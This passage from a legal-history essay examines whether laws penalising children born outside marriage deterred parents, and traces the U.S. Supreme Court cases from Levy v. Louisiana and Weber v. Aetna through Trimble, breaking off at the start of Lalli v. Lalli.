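The rise in births outside marriage after legislatures and courts removed the old penalties looks like the strongest evidence that the penalties deterred parents. In the United States, the share of births outside marriage rose from 3.8 per cent in 1940 to about 5 per cent in 1960, 11 per cent in 1970, 18 per cent in 1980, 32.6 per cent in 1994 and 41 per cent in 2009. It was 40 per cent in 2023. In England and Wales, the share passed half in 2021, at 51.3 per cent.

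The timing fits badly with the idea that abolishing the penalties caused the rise in births outside marriage. The American share of such births had been growing for decades before the Supreme Court first ruled for nonmarital children in 1968, and the English share began to climb in the mid-1950s, before the 1969 reform. The American share also levelled off after 2009, although no state had restored the old penalties.

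The rise in nonmarital births may also have led to the reforms, because as more voters had nonmarital children or grandchildren, legislators had more reason to give those children equal rights. Other changes, such as wider acceptance of couples living together, could have produced both the births and the reforms. The British Academy's *Happy families?* describes how couples in England and Wales married younger after the Second World War and then, from the early 1970s, later. Later marriage leaves more years in which a birth will be nonmarital. The nonmarital share of births also rises if married couples have fewer children, even when unmarried women have no more than before.

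This evidence does not rule out an effect from abolition. It may have contributed a little, perhaps by weakening general esteem for marriage. A better test would compare similar places that changed their laws at different times and track the birth rate among unmarried women, not just their share of all births.

### What the children paid

The harm to children is easier to see, but also hard to attribute to a particular law. The 1834 Act reduced poor relief generally, and King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025) reports an estimate that the cuts raised deaths among children under four by as much as 10 per cent. That figure covers all children, so it does not isolate the effect of the bastardy clauses. But an unmarried mother who had lost her claim on the father depended on relief more than most.

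In early twentieth-century England and Wales, infants born outside marriage died at roughly twice the rate of other infants. Their mothers were often poor and had to return to work soon after the birth, so poverty and separation from the mother may explain much of the gap. Legal rules contributed where they reduced what the father had to pay, but the bar on inheritance would have made little difference to a baby whose father owned nothing.

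Ireland, which the commissioners had held up as a model in 1834, later sent many unmarried mothers to institutions run mostly by religious orders. A state commission that investigated 18 of them reported in January 2021 that about 9,000 children, 15 per cent of those who passed through, had died there between 1922 and 1998. In 1945 and 1946 infants in the mother-and-baby homes died at almost twice the national rate for nonmarital children. Because this comparison is with children of the same legal status, that status alone cannot explain the difference.

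The commission blamed the women's harsh treatment mainly on the fathers and the women's own families, and said the state and the churches had supported it. Many survivors objected that this let the institutions off too lightly. On either view, social shame caused much of the harm. Shame may also have deterred some couples from having children outside marriage, but it led people to hide births too, so a low recorded figure is poor evidence of how many births it prevented.

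### Weak deterrent or no deterrent?

The evidence suggests that penalties on children can influence some parents, but it counts against a large and lasting effect. Some women in New Jersey probably avoided or ended pregnancies because of the cap, and an overseer in Machynlleth may have frightened parishioners for two years. But the 1834 clauses did not make nonmarital births rare, and the largest estimate of the New Jersey cap's effect came from the research design least able to separate the cap from other changes. The word "ineffectual" in *Weber* is accurate if it means that the penalties are too weak or uncertain to rely on, but too strong if it means that no parent ever responds.

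A state that must show a substantial connection between a penalty and fewer births could not do it with these studies. But an opponent who argues only that penalties are ineffective could also be proved wrong, because a better study might find that they reduce births.

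## Levy v. Louisiana (1968): the nonmarital child as a legal person

Louise Levy was a Black domestic servant in New Orleans who raised five children, all born outside marriage. She took them to Mass every Sunday and paid for them to attend a church school. On 12 March 1964 she went to the city's Charity Hospital with dizziness, chest pain and shortness of breath. According to the lawsuit that followed, the doctor did not take her blood pressure and sent her home with a tonic and tranquillisers. A week later she came back with severe symptoms. He told her she was not taking her medicine and made her an appointment with a psychiatrist for May. Three days later she was in a coma, and the hospital only then found that high blood pressure had caused uraemia, a build-up of waste in the blood. She died on 29 March.

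Thelma Levy, the children's legal guardian, sued under Louisiana's wrongful-death law, which let certain relatives claim damages from whoever caused a death. She asked for compensation for the children's loss and for the pain their mother had suffered before she died. The trial court dismissed the suit without hearing evidence, so the higher courts assumed the allegations were true.

The statute gave the claim to the dead person's "child or children" and expressly included adopted children. It did not mention birth outside marriage, but Louisiana's courts had read "child" as "legitimate child" since 1907. The state appeal court kept that reading, reasoning that the exclusion "discourages bringing children into the world out of wedlock". It saw no constitutional problem because the rule did not discriminate by race, colour or creed.

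### The welfare expulsions of 1960

Louisiana had recently tried to discourage nonmarital births on a much larger scale. In 1960 its legislature barred welfare to any woman who had a nonmarital child after she began receiving it, until she proved that she had ended her "illicit relationships" and kept a suitable home. Mississippi and Florida already had "suitable home" laws, according to Chilton's *Social Control through Welfare Legislation*. Louisiana's attorney general, Jack Gremillion, applied the new rule retroactively, and 22,500 children lost their benefits, according to *Welfare Rights outside the Courts* (2016). *The Staying Power of Marriage Inequality* (Mutcherson, 2025) puts the number above 23,000.

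*The Court Acknowledges the Illegitimate* (Gray and Rudovsky, 1969) reports that 95 per cent of these children were Black, although Black families had made up only two-thirds of the welfare caseload a few months earlier. The rule was part of a package of laws that legislators passed in retaliation for the court-ordered integration of New Orleans schools. The package also made it a crime to have two or more nonmarital children, punishable by up to a year in prison for either parent, and took away both parents' right to vote for five years after a nonmarital birth. Governor Jimmie Davis accused the mothers of running "baby factories for money". A group of British women flew supplies to New Orleans in a campaign called Operation Feed the Babies.

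Arthur Flemming, the federal secretary of health, education and welfare, held a hearing but let Louisiana's plan stand. In January 1961 his department announced that states could no longer refuse a child aid because the home was unsuitable while leaving the child to live there. This became known as the Flemming Rule. Cutting off money for food would not improve a bad home. But the rule did not end every welfare penalty on nonmarital children. In 1967 Louisiana still had a law denying benefits to a nonmarital child whose mother already had two or more older nonmarital children.

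### The lawyers and the racial argument

Gremillion also filed a brief against the Levy children in the U.S. Supreme Court. Norman Dorsen argued the children's side with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union. *Intersectionality and the Constitution of Family Status* (Mayeri 2017) describes how they worked with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law group, and with Harry Krause, the legal scholar who compared Norway and Sweden. Krause had laid out the constitutional argument in an article, *Equal Protection for the Illegitimate*. The Fund asked him to show the justices that laws supposedly about morals fell heavily on Black families.

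Krause, Greenberg and Clark (1967), in *Motion for Leave to File Brief Amicus Curiae and Accompanying Brief*, calculated that 95.8 per cent of the people affected by the exclusion were Black. They took Louisiana's nonmarital births in 1965, 8,276 to Black mothers and 1,158 to white mothers, and subtracted the children likely to be adopted, because an adopted child could sue over an adoptive parent's death. Going by national figures, about 70 per cent of white nonmarital children were adopted, but only about 4 per cent of the others. That left 7,945 Black children and 347 white ones. Louisiana's ban on interracial adoption made the gap harder to close.

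The figure is an estimate, because it applies national adoption rates to one state's births in a single year. But even before adjustment for adoption, Black children accounted for 88 per cent of those births. Krause and his colleagues argued that the courts' reading of "child" now fitted a pattern of Louisiana laws that disguised racial discrimination. They did not claim that the courts had first adopted that reading out of racism.

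On deterrence, they pointed out that the birth rate among unmarried women had more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, while such penalties were in force. A rise alone is weak evidence. Their better argument was one of principle, that a state should not "penalise one in order to evoke guilt feelings in another". In *Oyama v. California* (1948), the Supreme Court had struck down a rule that made it harder for the American child of a Japanese immigrant to keep land the parent had paid for. They said the parent's status could not justify a burden on the child.

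They suggested that Louisiana could punish sex outside marriage directly, but conceded in a footnote that much of the harm from fining or jailing parents for the birth would fall on the child. A state that accepts both points will struggle to find a penalty for the birth that affects only the parent.

### From "nonpersons" to equal treatment

Six of the nine justices sided with the children on 20 May 1968. None of the opinions mentioned race, so the case became about birth status alone. In *Levy v. Louisiana Ex Rel. Charity Hospital*, Justice William O. Douglas (1968) began from the premise that illegitimate children are not "nonpersons". His only support was that they "are humans, live, and have their being", which made them persons under the Equal Protection Clause.

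Douglas hardly needed to argue that a human child is a person. That premise established only that the children could invoke the Equal Protection Clause, which protects "any person", not that Louisiana had violated it. He relied on the children being human and alive, so he left open what else might qualify as a person, such as a digital mind. Douglas noted that a corporation, though not human, was already a person under the clause for some purposes, and he asked whether one would lose its right to sue because its founders were all bastards.

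Douglas wrote that the test was whether the state had drawn a rational line, but he added that the Court was especially sensitive about "basic civil rights" and that this case involved the intimate tie between a child and a mother. He did not say how much more this required Louisiana to prove. Gray and Rudovsky, who had helped write the children's brief, complained about this ambiguity.

Whatever the standard, Douglas thought the exclusion failed because the children's birth had nothing to do with the wrong done to their mother. The doctor's alleged negligence was the same whether or not she had married. Her children depended on her and lost what any dependent child would lose, so he saw no reason for the people responsible to escape paying. He also argued that nonmarital children, who had to pay taxes and serve in the army like other citizens, should have the same rights in return.

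Douglas concluded that discriminating against the children was unjustified when "no action, conduct, or demeanor of theirs" could be relevant to their mother's death. This is narrower than the responsibility argument, because he did not say that a state may never burden children to influence their parents. The Court stated that broader principle four years later in *Weber*.

Gray and Rudovsky thought his words could already support it. They compared the case to *Robinson v. California* (1962), in which the Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for being addicted to drugs, because people can become addicted innocently or involuntarily. Nobody chooses to be born outside marriage either, and a child can't give up that status the way an addict might give up a drug.

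Douglas did not answer the state court's claim about deterrence in *Levy* itself, but Gray and Rudovsky did. They wrote that it would be remarkable if a couple decided against having a child because the child could not sue over their deaths. They also argued that the exclusion defeated the statute's purpose, which was to support dependants and make wrongdoers pay. They conceded that people who knew about the whole range of penalties on nonmarital children might be deterred somewhat.

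### The mother's claim in Glona

Douglas addressed deterrence in a companion case that the Court decided the same day. Minnie Glona lived in Texas, and her nonmarital son died in a car accident in Louisiana. Texas law would have let her sue, but Louisiana law did not.

In *Glona v. American Guarantee Liability Insurance Company*, the claimant was the mother, whose conduct the state wanted to discourage, so Douglas (1968) could not rely on her innocence. He instead found no rational basis for believing that barring mothers from suing over their children's deaths would reduce nonmarital births. It would be "farfetched", he wrote, to think that women had children in order to collect such damages. The exclusion did benefit whoever had negligently killed the child. Douglas answered the concern that women might falsely claim to be the mother by saying that courts could require proof.

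Louisiana's other rules made its position look even stranger. A mother could inherit from a nonmarital son she had acknowledged. If someone killed his horse and he later died, she could sue over the horse. If he died in a workplace accident and she had depended on him financially, she could receive workers' compensation.

In *Glona*, then, Douglas could not use the responsibility argument to support the ineffectiveness argument. He was surely right about this rule, since few parents plan for a child's violent death. But he considered the rule in isolation, and many penalties would look trivial if judges tested them that way. Louisiana could have answered that its penalties worked together by making nonmarital births shameful. The weak results of the heavier penalties in 1834 and in New Jersey make that answer doubtful but do not refute it.

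The reasoning also did little for unmarried parents as a group. Glona won because the penalty was ineffective, so a state might still defend one that worked. Mayeri (2015), in *Marital Supremacy and the Constitution of the Nonmarital Family*, argues that the cases of this period treated the punishment of innocent children as the wrong, and so left the goal of promoting marriage intact. Murray thinks *Levy* and *Glona* changed less than people remember and can be read as reflecting a preference for marriage.

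### Harlan's dissent

Justice Harlan, joined in dissent by Justices Hugo Black and Potter Stewart, called the two decisions "constitutional curiosities". He argued that the majority had misunderstood wrongful-death law. At common law nobody could sue over another person's death. Louisiana had created that right by statute, so it had to decide who would have it. Because courts cannot easily measure what one person's life is worth to another, legislatures had relied on formal family categories, which were often arbitrary.

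Harlan noted that a grown man could sue over the death of parents he did not love, even if he inherited a fortune from them. A wife could sue over her husband's death while living with another man. Yet a child raised by neighbours as their own could not sue over the neighbours' deaths. Douglas had quoted Edmund's protest in *King Lear* against being called a bastard, and Harlan replied that a man could sue even if, like Edmund, he had spent his life plotting against his family. If love and dependence did not matter for anyone else, Harlan saw no reason why Louise Levy's devotion to her children should decide their case.

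Harlan argued that Louisiana had not excluded all nonmarital children. He cited a 1944 state decision for the view that a child could sue if the parent had formally acknowledged the child, which took only a few hours. (The appeal court in *Levy* had said more bluntly that "child" meant "legitimate child".) Harlan thought that if a state may expect couples to marry, or at least to acknowledge their children, it could enforce this by reserving family rights for those who did. Relying on documents would also spare courts from investigating every claim of parentage.

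Justice Harlan, dissenting, found the talk of "nonpersons" preposterous, since the children lost only rights that depended on a family relationship. His corporate comparison was also better than Douglas's. If a company's founders neglect the formalities of incorporation, the law may deny the benefits to everyone involved, including those who did nothing wrong.

Harlan also did not accept that the doctor would have escaped liability. Louise Levy was survived by a parent, who could have sued under the old rule because the law did not count her children. After the Court's decision, the children's claim would displace the grandparent's.

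Douglas answered only that the Equal Protection Clause limits the legal lines a state may draw, which is true but does not explain what was wrong with this one. A stronger reply is that only the mother could complete the formality, yet her children were penalised if she did not. But innocence alone cannot have been enough, because the child raised by neighbours is just as blameless and gained nothing from *Levy*.

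A better reason for treating the Levy children differently is that Louisiana already recognised their relationship with their mother when it required her to support them, but refused to recognise it when someone wrongfully ended that support. Nobody doubted that she was their mother, and a notarised acknowledgment would not have made it clearer. Krause and his colleagues traced the requirement that mothers acknowledge their children to Henri IV of France, who wanted to stop people from abandoning or swapping babies. That concern had no bearing on a claim against a doctor. Harlan's argument about documents is more persuasive for unmarried fathers.

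### What Louisiana did with the ruling

When the case returned to Louisiana, the state's Supreme Court considered whether the U.S. Supreme Court's decision let the Levy children sue or struck down every child's right to sue, either of which would have treated marital and nonmarital children equally. The court allowed the claim but suggested that the ruling covered only nonmarital children who had depended on the parent and whom the parent had openly accepted.

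Gray and Rudovsky objected that a marital child did not have to prove dependence. A child also could not make a parent accept them openly, just as the Levy children could not have made their mother go to a notary. Other states applied the ruling more generously. In 1968 Missouri's Supreme Court relied on it to let nonmarital children claim support from their fathers, a right Texas still denied Zoraida Gomez a year later.

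## Weber v. Aetna (1972): unjust to the child and ineffectual against the parent

No other child lost money when the Levy children won the right to sue. *Weber* was harder because six children had claims on a fixed sum.

Henry Stokes, a truck driver in Louisiana, was injured at work on 21 June 1967 and died of his injuries the next day. He and his wife, who was in a mental hospital, had four children between the ages of three and eleven. For three years he had lived with Willie Mae Weber. They had a one-year-old daughter, Lisa, and Weber gave birth to a son, Joseph, the following January.

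The lawyers agreed that Stokes, Weber and the five children had lived openly as one family on his earnings. In *Stokes v. Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co.* (1969), the Louisiana Court of Appeal remarked that this agreement partly contradicted its own findings in an earlier case about the family, but no later court questioned it. Nobody disputed that Stokes was the father of all six children.

Henry Clyde Stokes could not have acknowledged Lisa or Joseph, even before a notary, because he was still married to someone else when they were conceived. The transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Willie Mae Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1972) shows that one of the justices asked what this bar was for. Weber's lawyer, Vanue Lacour, guessed that Louisiana had kept it from older civil law to discourage illicit relationships. He added that it had also covered the children of incest and,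 while Louisiana banned interracial marriage, the children of interracial couples.

### Dividing 65 per cent

Louisiana gave a dead worker's dependants part of his weekly wage for 400 weeks. One child alone received 32.5 per cent, two shared 46.25 per cent, and three or more shared 65 per cent, the maximum for all dependants combined. Marital children and acknowledged nonmarital children both counted as "children". An unacknowledged child was an "other dependent", in the eighth and last rank, and received only whatever remained after the higher ranks' shares.

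Suppose Stokes had earned $100 a week. His four marital children would have shared $65 a week, or $16.25 each, and his two nonmarital children would have received nothing. If all six had shared equally, each would have received $10.83. With *n* nonmarital children, each child's equal share would be 65/(4 + *n*) dollars a week.

On these figures, equal shares would have cut each of the four children's payments by $5.42 a week, or a third. These four were no more to blame for their father's conduct than Lisa and Joseph were.

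Under the old rule, the loss to a nonmarital child depended heavily on how many marital children the father had. The table gives the weekly amount for each child when there are two nonmarital children, the wage is $100 and no widow claims.

| Marital children | Old rule: each marital child | Old rule: each nonmarital child | Equal shares: every child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $21.75 | $23.13 |
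| 1 | $32.50 | $16.25 | $21.67 |
| 2 | $23.13 | $9.38 | $16.25 |
| 3 | $21.67 | $0 | $13.00 |
| 4 | $16.25 | $0 | $10.83 |

A third marital child was enough to exclude the two unacknowledged children completely. Even when there were no marital children, two unacknowledged children received slightly less than two marital children would have, because the last rank had a less generous scale.

The actual sums were smaller because Louisiana capped payments at $35 a week. Over 400 weeks that came to $14,000, or $3,500 each for four children and about $2,333 each for six.

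Someone other than the employer had caused the accident, and the four children's grandmother sued on their behalf and settled for more than $14,000. The four then dropped their compensation claim, because an employer that paid compensation could reclaim it from such a settlement. The trial judge treated the compensation as used up, which left nothing for Lisa and Joseph, who had no share of the settlement.

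W. Henson Moore, the lawyer for Aetna, the employer's insurer, told the justices that if Aetna lost, it might have to pay Lisa and Joseph itself, and that it was too late to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. Lacour replied that Aetna had put itself in this position by relying entirely on the settlement. If Moore was right, Aetna would have paid Lisa and Joseph, and the four marital children would have lost nothing. In an ordinary case, with no settlement, the marital children would have received less.

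Moore also confirmed that if Stokes had lived but could no longer work, the benefits would have gone to him directly. He could then have spent them on all six children, since the ranking applied only upon his death.

### Ranked last, but not excluded

The state's appeal court avoided the constitutional question by holding that *Levy* came too late to help, because Stokes had died eleven months before that decision. The Louisiana Supreme Court addressed the question in *Stokes v. Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co.* (1970) and distinguished *Levy* on two grounds. The wrongful-death law in *Levy* had shut nonmarital children out altogether, whereas the compensation law only ranked them behind others. Also, a wrongdoer would have escaped paying in *Levy*, but nobody escaped paying here. The court saw nothing wrong with a preference that protected "legally recognized family relationships".

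Lacour had a good answer on the ranking. An uncle or a maid who lived in the household and depended on the worker could also claim in the last rank. The law placed Lisa and Joseph in that rank because Stokes had supported them, and gave no weight to their being his children.

Three of the Louisiana judges sided with Weber. Barham (1970), in *Stokes v. Aetna Casualty and Surety Company*, argued that workers' compensation was really a welfare scheme, which employers paid for by charging the public higher prices. In his view, the state owed every child the same duty of support, so it could not prefer some children when it had someone else meet that duty. Barham disagreed with *Levy*, but thought it would be inconsistent to count a nonmarital child as a "child" under one law and not the other.

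On 24 April 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Louisiana decision by eight votes to one. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for seven of the eight, including Potter Stewart, who had dissented in *Levy*. Powell dismissed the attempts to confine *Levy* as "finely carved distinctions". He wrote that the point of *Levy* was equal treatment of the people who could recover, whether or not a wrongdoer went free. Because Lisa and Joseph were dependent children, Louisiana had to treat them like other dependent children.

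### Family life and proof

Powell asked what legitimate interest the distinction promoted and what fundamental personal rights it might endanger. He accepted that protecting the family was an important interest, but objected that this law did nothing to protect it, because nobody would "shun illicit relations" to preserve a future child's claim to workers' compensation.

That is hard to dispute for this rule. To be deterred, a man would have to expect to die at work and leave enough marital children to use up the benefits. He would also have to care about the nonmarital child's share, yet have no other reason that would already have stopped him from having the child.

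Harding (1973), in *Family Law*, finds a further objection implied in Powell's opinion. A compensation law exists to replace the support that dependants have lost. Using it to discourage births outside marriage works against that purpose, because the state has to withhold money from some of the dependants it set out to help. This might explain why the Court treated inheritance differently in *Labine*, since intestacy law does not exist mainly to support children in need.

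Powell also rejected the possible defense that nonmarital children are usually less close to their fathers, because only people who had depended on the dead worker could recover under Louisiana's law. A child under 18 who lived with the worker automatically counted as dependent. A child who lived elsewhere had to prove dependency, and Louisiana courts had required the same proof from marital children whose parents had separated.

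The same requirement limited the number of new claimants. A stranger who claimed after the funeral to be the dead man's son would get nothing unless the man had been supporting him. The ruling therefore did nothing for a nonmarital child whose father had never supported him. Joseph was an exception to the requirement, because he was born after his father's death and could not have depended on him. Powell said only that Louisiana should treat Joseph like a marital child born after the father's death, who could claim.

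Powell thought his decision would not increase the burden of proof, which was slightly too optimistic. Previously, an unacknowledged child claiming in the last rank had to prove dependence but not necessarily paternity. To claim as a child, he would now have to prove both. The added burden was modest, though, because the people best able to prove paternity are usually those who lived with the father.

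### The closing passage

After concluding that the distinction bore "no significant relationship" to the purposes of workers' compensation, Powell added a five-sentence paragraph that became far better known than the rest of the opinion.

He began by saying that the status of illegitimacy had long expressed society's condemnation of "irresponsible liaisons". He did not object to the condemnation, and the word "irresponsible" suggests that he shared it. Mayeri's complaint that these cases left the preference for marriage intact applies most to this statement. The statement is also incomplete as history, because states gave other reasons for the penalties besides disapproval.

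His second sentence was that "visiting this condemnation on the head of an infant is illogical and unjust". These are separate charges. Condemning an infant for a liaison is illogical because the infant took no part in it, and unjust if the infant also suffers for it. A legislator could escape the charge of illogic by admitting that the child is innocent and that the penalty is purely a way to influence adults, but the charge of injustice would remain.

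Powell then invoked what he called a basic concept of the legal system, that "legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility or wrongdoing". This cannot mean that the law never burdens the blameless, because governments tax, draft and quarantine people without accusing them of anything. Powell's own ruling would also take money from blameless marital children in an ordinary case, where no settlement covered the loss.

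The principle makes more sense if it covers only burdens that the law imposes because of somebody's misconduct. Such a burden should fall on the person who misbehaved. This reading rules out the old ranking but not the new division. Lisa got nothing because her parents had broken a rule. In the $100 example, her half-brother Anthony would get $10.83 instead of $16.25 because six children shared the money, whether or not anyone was at fault.

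The fourth sentence contains both arguments against the penalties. Powell wrote that "no child is responsible for his birth" and that penalising the child was "an ineffectual—as well as an unjust—way of deterring the parent". The sentence begins with "obviously", which fits the first claim but not the second, for which he cited no evidence about births. His earlier remark about workers' compensation concerned one small benefit, but here he was writing about penalties on nonmarital children in general. The results in England after 1834 and in New Jersey suggest that such penalties have weak and uncertain effects rather than none.

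Powell concluded that courts could not stop people from despising these children, but could strike down laws that discriminated by birth when "no legitimate state interest, compelling or otherwise" justified them. Taken literally, this contradicts his earlier statement that protecting the family was a legitimate and important interest. He must have meant that the interest did not justify this law because the law did not serve it. Strictly, then, the decision rests on the poor fit between the law and its aims, and the moral argument supports a conclusion Powell had already reached. The Court nevertheless used the moral argument again when it considered children whose parents had broken immigration law.

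### Would one argument be enough?

Harding thinks the responsibility argument could have defeated the law on its own, because only a compelling state objective could excuse a penalty on innocent children, however well the penalty worked. Harding admits that Powell did not say this explicitly.

The Court did not treat a child's innocence as enough to strike down a law. The daughter who lost her father's estate in *Labine* had no more control over her birth than Lisa Weber, yet Powell distinguished that case instead of overruling it. Lower courts noticed this. Harding describes a 1972 case in which three federal judges applied *Weber* and still upheld a New Jersey welfare programme limited to families whose parents had married in a ceremony. They thought the state could refuse to subsidise a household that broke its laws against fornication and adultery. The Supreme Court reversed them the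 next year.

The ineffectiveness argument is even weaker without the injustice argument. It fails as soon as somebody finds a penalty that deters parents, and it is most convincing against trivial penalties. Almost nobody plans a family around workers' compensation, but some parents might be deterred if the state denied their child schooling or medical care. Because the argument weakens as penalties become more severe, it cannot be the main objection to penalising children.

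Harding gives an example, which the Court did not discuss, where the two arguments lead to different results. Louisiana might have wanted to encourage fathers to acknowledge children who already existed, not to stop people from having them. A penalty could plausibly achieve that, because the father may well love the child and can protect it with a simple declaration before a notary. The ineffectiveness argument would then fail. The responsibility argument would still apply, because a baby can't control whether its father acknowledges it, just as it can't control whether he marries.

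The two arguments are strongest together. Penalising a child for what a parent did is unjust, so the state should need a good reason and some evidence that the penalty works. The state cannot meet that standard because the evidence is poor. The combined argument does not require proof that no parent has ever responded to such a penalty, and it allows that a sufficiently grave aim could outweigh the injustice.

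A state that still wants to discourage births outside marriage can apparently penalize the parents instead, according to a constitutional commentary reposted by Chan Robles. The commentary cites *Parham v. Hughes* (1979).

### Blackmun's narrower ground

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that Lisa and Joseph should win, but only because Louisiana had forbidden their father to acknowledge them. He would have left open the case of a child whose father could have made the acknowledgment before a notary but did not. He read Powell's opinion as protecting that child too, which he thought went further than the case required.

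Powell had also mentioned the bar on acknowledgment, writing that the burdens of illegitimacy become "doubly" heavy when neither parent nor child can lighten them. At oral argument, a justice had pressed Lacour on whether the case would be different without the bar. Lacour first said it would, then said he would still argue that the exclusion was unconstitutional.

Blackmun's caution has some merit. Courts usually avoid deciding more than they need to, and his rule would have let Louisiana keep an incentive that might do some good. But the rule would have had strange results for the children. The child of an adulterous father could claim an equal share because the law barred him from acknowledging the child, while the child of a bachelor who neglected to do so could not. Louisiana could also have satisfied Blackmun by repealing the bar, which would have left many unacknowledged children no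 better off. As Harding points out, if the objection is that a child should not lose money over something beyond its control, it makes no difference whether the father was unable to acknowledge the child or merely failed to.

### Rehnquist's dissent

Rehnquist, the only dissenter, thought *Levy* had been wrongly decided. He conceded that a fair-minded person might find it illogical and unjust to condemn an infant for its parents' liaison. But he read the Equal Protection Clause as requiring only that some conceivable set of facts might justify the distinction, not that state laws be logical or just "in the common meaning of those terms".

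Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, could easily think of reasons for Louisiana's ranking. A worker would probably prefer his compensation to go to his marital children over nonmarital ones he had not acknowledged. The ranking also avoided disputes about paternity, especially over a child born after the father's death. The bar on acknowledging the children of adultery might be one of several laws meant to discourage such relationships, and he thought judges should not decide whether it succeeded or was wise. He added that compensation schemes always draw somewhat arbitrary lines, and that nobody thinks it unconstitutional to rank a worker's parents above his first cousins without asking whom he loved more.

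Rehnquist's larger complaint was about judges' power. He objected that the Constitution does not mention "fundamental personal rights" and that Powell had never said which one was at stake. He compared the phrase to "freedom of contract", which the Court had read into the Fourteenth Amendment and used against laws regulating wages until it abandoned the doctrine in 1937. He also cited *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), in which the Court had applied the lenient rational basis test to welfare payments for people in severe poverty. He saw no reason to apply a stricter test to workers' compensation than to payments people needed for food and rent.

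Rehnquist correctly objected that Powell did not name the right involved, so a good reply should not depend on there being one. It can start from the word "equal". When a legislature ranks parents above first cousins, it relies on a difference between the claimants, since parents are usually closer to a worker than cousins are. Deterrence provides no such difference between Lisa and Anthony, only a reason to think that paying Lisa less might influence some other adults. By that reasoning, Louisiana could cut compensation for the children of dangerous drivers because doing so might make someone else drive more slowly.

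Workers' compensation was due because Stokes's wages had stopped, and those wages had supported Lisa as well as Anthony. This differs from cases where the law gives a child more because of what a parent did, such as the pension a dead soldier's child receives for the soldier's service.

Rehnquist's own test isn't in the text of the Equal Protection Clause either. The clause does not mention conceivable facts, and deciding whether facts "justify" a law requires some view of which purposes and methods are acceptable. He also accepted that judges should be suspicious of racial distinctions, although the clause protects "any person" and does not mention race. He could defend that exception from the history of the amendment, which Congress proposed after the Civil War, but he, like the majority, had still gone beyond the words.

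This reply answers the deterrence argument but not his other reasons, because proof of paternity and a father's wishes do concern the claimants themselves. Those reasons fail on the facts. Nobody disputed paternity, and every claimant had to have depended on Stokes or, like Joseph, been born after his death. Stokes's failure to acknowledge two children is not evidence of his wishes, because the law did not allow him to acknowledge them.

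The other justices did not adopt Rehnquist's test. In *Jimenez v. Weinberger* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Dandridge* and relied on *Weber* to strike down a limit on nonmarital children's Social Security benefits. In *Trimble* it held that a state needs more than the "mere incantation of a proper state purpose". In 1978 Rehnquist was still voting on the basis of his earlier dissents.

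## Inheritance from fathers in the United States, 1971 to 1988: the distinctions that survived

In 1971, a year before *Weber*, the U.S. Supreme Court let Louisiana give Ezra Vincent's whole estate to his brothers and sisters, although he left a six-year-old daughter, Rita. Vincent and Rita's mother, Lou Bertha Patterson, had begun living together in 1961, when he was 69 and she was 41. Within two months of Rita's birth, they went to a notary, and he acknowledged her as his daughter. He lived with them until he died without a will in 1968.

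Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority in *Labine v. Vincent* that the Constitution left such rules to the legislature. He distinguished *Levy* because Louisiana had put no "insurmountable barrier" in Rita's way. Her father could have left her up to a third of his property by will, married her mother, or stated in his acknowledgment of paternity that he wished to legitimate her.

Rita could not have done any of these things herself. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, also rejected the contrast with *Levy*, because Louise Levy could have acknowledged her children too.

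Brennan noticed a contradiction between two of the usual defences of disinheritance, that it encouraged marriage, as the state court had said, and that it reflected what most fathers wanted. The rule could encourage marriage only if unmarried fathers generally wanted their children to inherit, and then it would not reflect their wishes. He counted 20 states whose statutes let acknowledged children inherit equally from their fathers and three that did not require acknowledgment. Only four states, including Louisiana, had statutes expressly excluding nonmarital children from their fathers' estates.

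### Proof of dependence: *Mathews v. Lucas*

Ruby and Darin Lucas lived with both parents until they separated in 1966. Their father, Robert Cuffee, died two years later. The Social Security Act paid benefits to a dead worker's child who had depended on him when he died, meaning he was living with the child or contributing to the child's support.

Congress excused many children from proving this. It presumed that marital children were dependent. It presumed the same of a nonmarital child if the father had acknowledged the child in writing, a court had named him as the father or ordered him to pay support, or the child could inherit from him under state law. Ruby and Darin met none of these conditions. Officials accepted that Cuffee was their father but refused to pay.

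In *Mathews v. Lucas* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal of Social Security survivors' benefits to two nonmarital children who had not proved that they depended on their father when he died. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that most marital children depend on their fathers, and that checking every family would be expensive. Unlike the children in *Weber*, any nonmarital child could qualify on equal terms by proving dependence.

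The rule was weak because a marital child whose father had walked out years earlier could collect without proving dependence on him. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that "administrative convenience" was too weak a reason to add to the burdens of children born outside marriage. Because one presumption of dependence relied on state inheritance law, a state that disinherited a child could also make it harder for that child to get a federal benefit. Blackmun defended this link by arguing that a state's inheritance law roughly reflects what people there think a father owes his child.

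### A $2,500 car: *Trimble v. Gordon*

Sherman Gordon lived in Chicago with Jessie Trimble and their daughter, Deta Mona. In January 1973 an Illinois court found that he was her father and ordered him to pay $15 a week, which he did. He died in a homicide the next year, at 28. He had no will, and his only property was a Plymouth car worth about $2,500. Under Illinois law it went to his parents, brother, sisters and half-brother.

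The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in *Trimble*. Justice Powell repeated the passage from *Weber* about penalising children and added that they "can affect neither their parents' conduct nor their own status". He accepted that Illinois could demand better proof from a nonmarital child claiming from a father. But a court had established Deta Mona's paternity, and the statute still excluded her because her parents had not married.

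Powell also rejected Black's argument about barriers. He reasoned that the intestacy statute would not have applied if Gordon had made a will, so the possibility of making one could not show that the statute was fair. He did not overrule *Labine*, but wrote that the newer analysis controlled where the two differed.

Justice Rehnquist thought the method incoherent because a challenger had to persuade the judges that the legislature had a particular purpose, and then that it had passed a law badly suited to that purpose. This is less odd than he suggested, since legislators can sincerely worry about false claims and still write a rule that excludes true ones. A judge can check whether a rule does this without guessing at anyone's motives.

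### A son without a court order: *Lalli v. Lalli*

Mario Lalli died in New York in January 1973 without a will, leaving a widow, Rosamond. Robert Lalli, aged 25, and his sister Maureen, 23, claimed a share of his estate as his children. Mario had supported them both. Robert produced a notarised document in which Mario consented to the marriage of "Robert Lalli who is my son", and sworn statements that Mario had often and openly called them both his children.

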